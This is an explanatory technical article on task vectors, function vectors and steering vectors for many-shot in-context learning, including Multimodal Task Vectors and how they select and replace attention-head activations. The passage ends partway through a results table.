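# Task vectors for many-shot in-context learning and what they reveal about their examples

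## In-context learning, context windows and activations

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the technique to Brown and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. Anyone who can write a prompt can use it, but the examples take up room in the prompt, and the model has to process them for every new question. Researchers can avoid this with task vectors, by recording some of the numbers the model computes while it reads the examples and later using those numbers in place of the examples. Since the numbers come from the examples, they may also reveal something about them.

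Suppose a bank wants to sort the messages its customers send. The prompt might look like this:

```
My card still hasn't come. -> card_delivery
The machine kept my card. -> card_swallowed
You took the payment twice. -> duplicate_charge
I ordered a card two weeks ago and have nothing yet. ->
```

A capable model continues with "card_delivery". Nothing in the prompt states the rule. The model has to work out from three lines that the job is to classify, that the answer is a short label with an underscore, and that this bank files a late card under "card_delivery" and not under "late_card". Each of the three complete lines is a demonstration, or shot, and the unfinished line is the query. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, write such a prompt as

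$$I = [(x_1 : y_1), (x_2 : y_2), \dots, (x_n : y_n), Q],$$

with inputs $x$, correct outputs $y$ and a query $Q$. A prompt with $n = 0$ is zero-shot, one with a handful of demonstrations is few-shot, and one with hundreds or more is many-shot.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words for its current models. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once, and for years it limited how many examples in-context learning could use. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for about a hundred of the bank's messages at twenty tokens a line. GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens.

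In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues published the first large study of what larger context windows make possible. They put hundreds and then thousands of demonstrations into a prompt, sometimes a whole dataset, and reported substantial gains over few-shot prompts on a variety of tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe these early results as competitive with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. But *MachineLearningLM* (2025) cites the same study for the observation that models often fail to learn standard machine-learning tasks even from many demonstrations, and that they rely on imitating the example nearest to the query. It adds that gains often flatten after a handful of examples.

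Later results depend heavily on the task. Chung and colleagues tested up to 128 demonstrations on classification, including a collection of bank customers' queries called BANKING77, and on mathematics problems and questions about detective stories, where every demonstration included a worked chain of reasoning. Accuracy on classification rose steadily. On the reasoning tasks, models without a built-in reasoning mode became erratic and often got worse. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, could lose accuracy as demonstrations were added. Models that reason before they answer did improve. Qwen3-14B went from 66.18% to 73.07% on geometry between 16 and 128 demonstrations, while writing 24% less reasoning per question. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.76% on the same 128-demonstration prompts.

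One explanation for many-shot gains is that a long prompt works as a lookup table, from which the model copies the most similar entry. Chung and colleagues tested this by comparing demonstrations that resembled the query with ones that did not. The similar ones worked better on BANKING77, as the lookup explanation predicts, but worse on the reasoning tasks, probably because two problems can read alike and still need different solutions. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) also reports a drop. In settings where random demonstrations already did worse than none, replacing them with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the order of the same demonstrations, accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of demonstrations grew, but accuracy on classification stayed stable.

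Lengthening a prompt can itself reduce accuracy, even when the added material is good. In an experiment from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, adding more good material first raised accuracy and then pushed it below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. For translation into languages with little training data, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) finds that gains level off somewhere between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, and that performance declines near the limit of the context window, more steeply for some models than for others. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance beyond 900 examples, even in larger models. In the same work, three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but only fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

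*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it, shows the steepest fall. Most models solved 25–35% of the tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% when it exceeded 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. Longer contexts also contain more to learn, so length alone does not explain the drop.

These studies don't establish a single threshold, which is unsurprising because 900 short messages may take fewer tokens than 128 worked proofs. Newer models also handle long inputs far better. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens on the company's eight-needle test, which measures how well a model retrieves passages hidden in a long text. But retrieval is a different skill from learning a rule, and a model could retrieve perfectly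 and still gain nothing from its five-hundredth demonstration. Anyone who compresses hundreds of demonstrations into something smaller should therefore compare the result with the prompt that works best, which may not be the longest.

### What a picture costs

Images fill a context window much faster than text does. A vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, turns every image into a block of tokens that shares the window with the words. Qwen-VL, an open model that many task-vector studies use, needs 256 tokens for an image and has a window of 8,192 tokens, so 32 images (8,192 / 256) fill it, leaving no room for a question or answer. Huang and colleagues list the figures for the models they worked with in 2024; the last column comes from the same division.

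| Model | Tokens per image | Context window | Most images, with no text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-VL | 256 | 8,192 | 32 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 144 | 8,192 | 56 |
| Idefics2-8B | 64 | 8,192 | 128 |
| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 64 | 8,192 | 128 |

Five hundred demonstrations with one image each would use 128,000 tokens on Qwen-VL for the images alone, more than fifteen times the model's context window.

Even the demonstrations that fit did not help much. In *Where and What Matters*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-VL four demonstrations per prompt and measured an average accuracy of 52.59% over five datasets, against 51.96% with none. Accuracy rose from 35.21% to 42.00% on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs that users took themselves, but fell from 57.76% to 54.62% on OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge. Training may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues point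 out that many vision-language models learned from single image-text pairs, so their training included few prompts in which several images and texts alternate. Nobody could test by prompting whether Qwen-VL would have gained from three hundred demonstrations.

### Windows and prices in late 2026

Commercial models now have context windows far larger than 8,192 tokens, and several hundred image demonstrations can fit into one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. That would hold about 3,600 images at Qwen-VL's 256 tokens per image. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, has a window of a million tokens. Providers also cap the number of images per request. In March 2026, Anthropic raised its cap to 600 images or PDF pages for two of its models, according to *1M context is now generally available for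 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

Demonstrations in the prompt still cost money on every query. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A prompt with 500 demonstrations of 300 tokens each, enough for a small image and a sentence or two, runs to 150,000 tokens. At that price, the input costs $1.20 per query, or $12,000 for ten thousand queries. Cheaper models exist, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens. Very long prompts can cost extra, and for GPT-6 Astra the input price doubles once a request passes 272,000 tokens.

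Caching makes the query much cheaper. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the unchanging part of the prompt, here the demonstrations, and charges less to reuse them. Reuse costs $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reduces the $1.20 query to three or six cents, plus the price of the new question and answer. Filling the cache on GPT-6 Astra costs 25% more than an ordinary read. Google also charges for storage, at $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

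Caching does not remove the work of consulting the demonstrations. In a standard model, each token of the new question and of the answer must still be compared with all 150,000 stored tokens, which stay in memory the whole time. Huang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both give time and memory, alongside the limited context window, as reasons to compress demonstrations. Since they wrote, the window has become a much weaker reason for commercial models, and price has also become considerably weaker. But customers of commercial services normally cannot write into a model's activations, so task vectors are a technique for people who run models on their own hardware and must supply all the computing time and memory themselves.

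### Layers, heads and the last token

The models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, first with attention, which carries information from one token to another, and then with a feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately.

Several attention heads work in parallel within a layer. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and its output is the weighted sum

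$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a short vector that the head derives from token $j$. In the bank's prompt, one head might put most of its weight on the labels and another on the words about cards. If the layer has $H$ heads, each output contains $d/H$ numbers. The layer joins the $H$ outputs end to end, multiplies them by a matrix (the projection) and adds the result to the token's vector.

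In general, an activation is any list of numbers that a part of the model computes for a token. Huang and colleagues use the word specifically for the head's output $z_i$ before the projection, taken at the last token of the prompt.

The choice of the last token follows from the formula. The sum runs over $j \le i$, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the bank's prompt, the final arrow is the only position that can draw on all three demonstrations and the query. It is also the position from which the model computes the first token of its answer. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, so the demonstrations can affect that first token only through the outputs of the attention heads at the final arrow. If someone supplies the outputs that a prompt full of demonstrations would have produced, the model may answer as though the demonstrations were in its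 prompt. Task vectors depend on this, including the Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV) of Huang and colleagues, which store averages over many prompts.

Measurements consistently show that some attention heads carry much more information from the demonstrations to the query than others. Ma and colleagues recorded a query's activations with and without demonstrations before it. For a given model and task, large differences repeatedly appeared at the same heads. When the model or task changed, they appeared at different heads.

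The last token's activations are also small. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and $d = 4{,}096$, typical of a seven-billion-parameter model, has 1,024 heads with 128 numbers each. That makes 131,072 numbers at the final position, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. A cache, by contrast, grows with the prompt. In the simplest design, it stores two vectors per head for every token. At 16 bits per number, this takes about half a megabyte per token, or about 4.3 gigabytes for a full window of 8,192 tokens. Many newer models need less because their heads share these vectors.

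This much compression loses information. The attention heads at the final arrow gather what helps predict one token, but when an answer runs to several tokens, a model with the demonstrations in its prompt can go back to them for each one. The activations at the final arrow also mix the task with the current question. They contain information about the customer's missing card as well as the bank's system of labels, so anyone who wants only the labels has to remove the information about the card.

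## What a task vector is and how it differs from a steering vector

A task vector is a set of recorded activations that replaces the demonstrations in a later run. It can be a single activation from one layer or, as in MTV, averages for many attention heads. A steering vector is any vector inserted into a model's activations to change its behaviour. Every task vector is therefore a steering vector in this broad sense, but researchers make most steering vectors by taking activations from examples with the behaviour they want and subtracting activations from examples without it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of examples share, which a recorded activation would keep.

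### Recording a task at one layer

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning happens in two stages. The early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$ that represents the task, and the remaining layers apply that task to the query $x$. If $T$ is the transformer, the proposal is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S)),$$

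where $f$ depends on the demonstrations only through $\theta$. An ordinary run cannot confirm this, because the final arrow can draw on both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. Hendel and colleagues separated the stages with a dummy query, which stands in for the real one during recording. For antonyms, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on demonstrations followed by an arbitrary word: `wet → dry, full → empty, early → late, tall →`.
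2. Copy the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers.
3. Start a new run on `loud →` alone. After layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's activation with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

If the vector works, the model answers "quiet". With $h_L$ for the last token's activation after layer $L$ and $x'$ for the dummy query, the steps are

$$\theta = h_L([S, x']), \qquad h_L([x]) \leftarrow \theta.$$

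Overwriting the arrow's vector leaves the query intact, because the word "loud" has its own vector at its own position. Attention heads in the later layers can still draw on it. Since $\theta$ is recorded with a dummy query, it may contain traces of that query but not of the real one. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query during recording, which worked poorly.

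They tested the method on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, grammar, letter manipulation and facts such as capital cities. The seven open models had between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Development examples determined the best $L$, which was a similar intermediate layer even in models of different depths. On average, the vector preserved 80–90% of the accuracy of the full prompt, while the models managed only 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector. The accuracies for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks differed:

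| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Full prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The worst cases came from the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B. It translated 76% of English words into Spanish with the full prompt, 26% with the vector, and 10% with neither.

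If $\theta$ represents the task, different demonstrations of one task should produce similar vectors. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. On a two-dimensional map, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, and distances within a task were smaller than distances between tasks. Vectors within a cluster still differed, so each depended somewhat on its particular prompt.

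The vector can also override demonstrations in the prompt. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the inserted vector came from "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. Hendel and colleagues also converted each vector into a list of its highest-scoring vocabulary words. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the list included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the lists were mostly fragments such as "in", "and" and "m", so this method works only for some models.

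### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the task in individual attention heads. They took a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate task $t$ and averaged the output of each head $j$ in each layer $\ell$ at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

To find the heads that matter, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, as in `wet → late, full → dry, early → empty, loud →`, so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the head's effect is

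$$P(\text{quiet} \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}) - P(\text{quiet} \mid \tilde p).$$

Averaging this over many prompts and tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs, which they add to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model:

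$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h_L \leftarrow h_L + v_t,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. They can sum heads from different layers because $a_{\ell j}$ is the output after the projection, when each head's contribution has all $d$ numbers. The activations that Huang and colleagues use in MTV come from before the projection, so each must go back to its own head.

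Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding an average of GPT-J's whole activation, without selecting heads, gave an accuracy of only 9.5%. These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so they are not comparable with the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report. The vectors also worked on prompts in a different format from the demonstrations. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed sentences of the form `The word "x", means` with a correct antonym 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it.

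### Vectors made by subtraction

The standard recipe for a steering vector is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each prompt $p_i$ has one completion $c_i^+$ that shows the desired behaviour and one completion $c_i^-$ that shows its opposite. The vector is the mean difference in activations at one layer, and a multiplier $\alpha$ sets its direction and strength:

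$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ h_L(p_i, c_i^+) - h_L(p_i, c_i^-) \right], \qquad h_L \leftarrow h_L + \alpha v.$$

Their pairs consisted of the same multiple-choice question with either "A" or "B" at the end, so the subtraction cancelled the wording of the question. They added the result at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of answers that accept human correction rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with $\alpha = 1$ and fell to 0.45 with $\alpha = -1$. The vector meant to increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers with $\alpha = 1$, from 0.63 to 0.60. The mean difference is still in use, for instance in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). A steering vector for antonyms would need pairs such as `wet → dry` and `wet → damp`, and it would represent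 the difference between an opposite and another plausible answer.

Liu and colleagues also start from pairs for their in-context vectors, but keep the principal direction of the differences, the direction along which they are largest overall. If $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, then

$$u = \underset{\|u\| = 1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u^\top \delta_i)^2, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \lambda u_\ell \ \text{ for every layer } \ell,$$

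where $u_\ell$ is the part of the direction that belongs to layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$ is the strength. The formula fits $u$ and $-u$ equally well, so the user must also choose the sign. When the pairs differ in a consistent way, the mean and the principal direction are usually similar. The larger departure from Contrastive Activation Addition is that an in-context vector goes into every layer and every token. Descriptions of the method disagree on one detail. Panickssery and colleagues describe it as a change to the attention outputs, while Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, add the vector to each token's main activation.

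Demonstrations don't come as contrasting pairs, so researchers have to choose what to contrast. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) uses each question as the negative example and its answer as the positive one. Brumley and colleagues found that the choice greatly affects accuracy. Llama 2-Chat 7B capitalised 28.8% of words correctly on its own and 25.9% with an in-context vector made in the original style. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when they instead contrasted the right answer with a random string, and to 97.1% with the function vector.

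The order reversed when the goal was to change tone. The in-context vector scored 86.5% at turning negative reviews into positive text, compared with 23.8% for the unsteered model and 15.4% for the function vector. However, the steered text was much more repetitive, and the score excluded answers too garbled to grade. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace in-context learning in general. Their results favour vectors from selected heads for classification or question answering, where one answer is right.

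### Replacing an activation or adding to it

The methods differ in how they treat the current query. Let $m_1$ be the mean activation over prompts with demonstrations, $m_0$ the mean over prompts without them, and $h$ the activation for a new query without demonstrations. Replacement leaves the model with $m_1$. Adding the mean difference leaves it with

$$h + (m_1 - m_0) = m_1 + (h - m_0).$$

Addition and replacement give results that differ by $h - m_0$, which is what distinguishes this query from the average one. Addition keeps this difference, while replacement discards it, so later layers must recover the query from its own tokens. Addition also requires choosing a strength. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tries multipliers from 0.5 to 5 and reports the best. The vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) are much larger than the changes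 that occur naturally in the same models.

| Vector | What it contains | Where it goes | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task vector | One activation from one prompt | Last token, one layer | Replaces |
| Function vector | Average outputs of chosen heads, summed | Last token, one layer | Adds |
| Contrastive steering vector | Mean difference over pairs | Tokens after the prompt, one layer | Adds |
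| In-context vector | Principal direction of differences | All tokens, all layers | Adds |

MTV takes averages over prompts, as Todd and colleagues do, but uses them as replacements at many separate heads. Each prompt ends with a different query, so averaging tends to cancel out what is peculiar to any one query, and no dummy query is needed. Averaging also lets a vector draw on more demonstrations than any one prompt contains. According to Brumley and colleagues, the standard method for making a function vector averages over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, for a total of up to 1,000 demonstrations, though the model never processes more than ten together.

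Researchers no longer use these names consistently. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, run 256 queries with and without task information, average the differences, and add the result, which they call a task vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* subtracts the average over 15 prompts without demonstrations from the average over 15 prompts with them, and calls the result a function vector. By their formulas, both are steering vectors that contrast prompts that explain the task with prompts that don't. A claim about "task vectors" in a recent paper may therefore be about a difference, and the subtraction has already removed much of what the prompts had in common.

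### The weight-space namesake

Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for something else in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tune a model on a task and subtract its original weights from the new ones:

$$\tau_t = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $\tau_t$ to the original weights gives the model the skill, and subtracting it weakens the skill. Adding several such vectors together can combine their skills, and $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$ can approximate the vector for a task that relates to $A$ as $B$ relates to $C$. Hendel and colleagues reused the name "task vector" because their motivation was similar.

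The two objects have little else in common. A weight-space vector requires training, changes the model for every prompt and has as many numbers as the model has weights, which is seven billion for LLaMA 7B. The vector that Hendel and colleagues record from the same model has 4,096 numbers and does not change the weights. Both meanings are still in use. For example, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) is entirely about weight-space vectors.

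### How models form and use task vectors

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model comes to form such a vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. In one task, the model must infer a hidden list of weights $w$, different for each prompt, from pairs of $x$ and $w^\top x$. Given only a task vector and a query, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, even though its training did not reward forming a vector.

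These vectors were often weak. In some settings they were clearest after about four examples, shortly before the model's ordinary predictions stopped improving. With more examples, the information dispersed across the context. In deeper models it also spread over several layers, and in an eight-layer model the vector did hardly better than chance. Yang and colleagues prevented this by adding a training penalty for errors the model made with the vector alone. Accuracy with the vector then came close to accuracy with the full prompt, as long as they placed the vector in a middle or late layer. Their models are tiny and their tasks numerical, but the dispersal is a reason to doubt that a longer prompt always produces a better vector at one position.

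The small models formed no task vectors when a separator stood between each input and output, but Hendel and colleagues found task vectors in pretrained models at exactly such a separator, the arrow. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretrained models use the arrow's meaning. However, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that training a simplified transformer can turn the separators into weighted sums of the demonstrations. Their transformer has information about token positions, which the main models of Yang and colleagues lack, and this may explain the disagreement. According to *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), earlier work had not explained why ordinary training produces the mechanism in full transformers.

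We have better evidence about which parts of pretrained models are involved. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 models with up to seven billion parameters and compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling the function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

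Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that copying is an early step toward the more abstract mechanism.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) traced the steps within a prompt in Google's Gemma 1 2B, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. Some features detect that a pair such as "hot → cold" is an example of a task. These activate other features, mostly at the arrows, that make the model carry out the task. Disabling the detecting features also disables the others. One antonym feature is also active on "and" in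 "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears, so the demonstrations seem to activate something the model already uses in ordinary text.

It is less clear how the model processes a vector after insertion. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors stop working when inserted in late layers, and inferred that they trigger nonlinear computation there. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, find that the effect passes through the later layers largely linearly and depends most on a few attention heads. They trained their vectors directly, and these may behave differently from recorded ones.

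A vector may only be able to call up a task the model already knows, which is easier than teaching it a new rule. Horiba and colleagues split their vectors according to this distinction, into a part that favours all the candidate labels and a part that favours the correct one, and improved accuracy by changing the balance between the two.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes a direct test that keeps the task the same but swaps the output labels. The unmodified models followed the new labels, but the function vector's effect did not reverse. The vectors were also not always specific to their task. In the Llama model, the correct function vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In the Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, and three of the comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67.

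## How averaging puts hundreds of examples into one vector

Qwen-VL can read at most 32 images at once, so hundreds of image demonstrations cannot fit in one prompt. Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), a method Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, avoids this limit by splitting the demonstrations among many short prompts and averaging the model's activations across them. It then chooses which attention heads will receive the averages and writes them into those heads when a new question arrives, without changing the model's weights.

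### Averaging over separate passes

VizWiz consists of photographs and questions from blind and visually impaired people. One prompt might contain four photographs with their questions and answers, such as a tin with "What is in this can?" and "tomato soup", and then a fifth photograph with a question but no answer. The model reads this prompt once, in a single pass, and the software records every head's activation at the last token. The next pass uses other photographs and another query. Let $I_t$ be the prompt for pass $t$, with $N$ randomly selected demonstrations and a query. After $T$ passes, the mean activation of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

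$$\mu_{\ell h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{\ell h}(I_t),$$

where $z_{\ell h}(I_t)$ is the head's output before the projection, at the last token of $I_t$.

Nothing carries over from one pass to the next, so the model never reads more than $N$ demonstrations together. To see what the average keeps, write each activation as $z(I_t) = s_N + e_t$. Here $s_N$ is the head's average response to all possible prompts with $N$ demonstrations, and $e_t$ is whatever is peculiar to one prompt, such as the tin of soup or the final query. The mean is then

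$$\mu = s_N + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t.$$

If the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging 100 passes reduces it to a tenth of its single-pass value, and averaging 400 reduces it to a twentieth. More passes bring the mean closer to $s_N$ but don't change $s_N$, which changes only with the number of demonstrations per prompt.

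For questions about photographs, Huang and colleagues mostly used $N = 4$ and $T = 100$, for a total of 400 demonstrations. At 256 tokens per image, the demonstrations' images take up 102,400 tokens, or 12.5 times Qwen-VL's context window. The images in a single pass, including the query's, take up only 1,280 tokens, less than a sixth of the window. Text adds little to this, since images account for 93.4% of the tokens in VizWiz prompts, according to their conference slides.

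Based on the dimensions in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the mean activations for Qwen-VL contain 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 numbers, whatever $N$ and $T$ are. At 16 bits per number, they take up about a quarter of a megabyte. A simple cache, at half a megabyte per token, would need about 54 gigabytes for the same 400 images.

Compressing the demonstrations this much does not make them private. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* that MTV offers no privacy guarantee.

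### Choosing the heads

Replacing the activations of all 1,024 heads would cut the last token off from the new photograph and question, because it receives information about them only through its attention heads. If every head's output at that token were a stored average, and the prompt always ended with the same token, the model would begin every answer with the same word. Some heads therefore have to keep working normally, and the head mask determines which ones.

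Todd and colleagues scored heads one at a time for their function vectors. This can miss heads that help only in combination. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, searched for whole sets of heads instead, using a model that completes pictures. That model has 512 heads, which allows $2^{512}$ possible sets, far too many to try. Qwen-VL has $2^{1024}$. Nor can ordinary gradient descent adjust the mask directly, because it consists of yes-or-no choices. Hojel and colleagues turned to REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which adjusts the probability of each choice. Huang and colleagues adapted their search as follows:

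1. Give each head $k$ a probability of replacement $p_k = \sigma(\theta_k) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta_k})$, where $\theta_k$ is an adjustable number that starts at random.
2. Take a labelled example and draw 32 masks. In each mask, head $k$ gets $m_k = 1$ with probability $p_k$, and otherwise $m_k = 0$.
3. For each mask, write the mean activations into the heads with $m_k = 1$, run the model on the example's question, and record the loss $L(m)$, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability.
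4. Adjust every $\theta_k$ to make masks with a low loss more likely, then move on to the next example.
5. After the last example, draw the final mask from the resulting probabilities.

The fourth step relies on an identity that turns the gradient of an average loss into something the software can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_m[L(m)] = \mathbb{E}_m\left[ L(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m) \right].$$

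For independent yes-or-no choices, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(m)$ with respect to $\theta_k$ is simply $m_k - p_k$. The estimate from 32 masks is therefore

$$g_k = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{i=1}^{32} L(m^{(i)}) \left( m_k^{(i)} - p_k \right),$$

and the search moves $\theta_k$ in the opposite direction to $g_k$. Suppose a head has $p_k = 0.5$ and the search draws only four masks. The two that include the head have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, and the two that leave it out have losses of 2.0 and 1.8. Then

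$$g_k = \tfrac{1}{4} \left( 0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 1.8 \right) = -0.2,$$

so $\theta_k$ rises and the head becomes more likely to appear in later masks. The calculation needs only the model's losses, and no gradient ever passes through the model.

This search uses labelled examples in the format of the final task, separate from the demonstrations used to compute the mean activations. If users will send a photograph and a question with no demonstrations, the search uses prompts in that form, but the mean activations can still come from prompts with four or twenty demonstrations. Huang and colleagues regard this separation as an important difference from earlier methods, which obtained the activations and their locations together.

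The search's loss counts only the first token of the answer, so a mask gets credit for "tomato" whether or not "soup" follows. Each update is also noisy, because it relies on only 32 masks for information about 1,024 heads. In the published pseudocode, the search makes one update per example, or 100 updates in the main experiments. Hojel and colleagues made 600, each based on 32 masks for each of ten images, and kept the version that did best on held-out images. Ma and colleagues found that repeated runs of MTV's search did not consistently select the same heads, and that some selected heads had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

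### Answering a new question

For a new question, the software changes the activations at the last token according to the mask:

$$z_{\ell h} \leftarrow m_{\ell h}\, \mu_{\ell h} + (1 - m_{\ell h})\, z_{\ell h}.$$

Heads with $m_{\ell h} = 1$ output the stored average, and the others process the new photograph and question as usual. The averaged demonstrations take up no tokens, so the prompt still has room for a few ordinary ones.

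Like other task vectors, MTV requires access to the model's internals, which limits it to open models, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on questions about photographs

The published results date from 2024 and come from models that are now old. Qwen-VL came out in 2023, and its family has since reached versions 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which appear in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Qwen 3.5 combines ordinary attention with gated DeltaNet, so anyone who applied MTV to it would first have to decide which outputs to average. Newer task-vector methods have also outperformed MTV on the original models.

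Huang and colleagues tested four models on VizWiz and OK-VQA. For each dataset, they used 400 training demonstrations to compute the mean activations and 100 training examples to select the heads, then measured accuracy on the validation set. With MTV, the models received no demonstrations in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | 4 in prompt | 8 in prompt | MTV |
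|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **VizWiz** | | | | |
| Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
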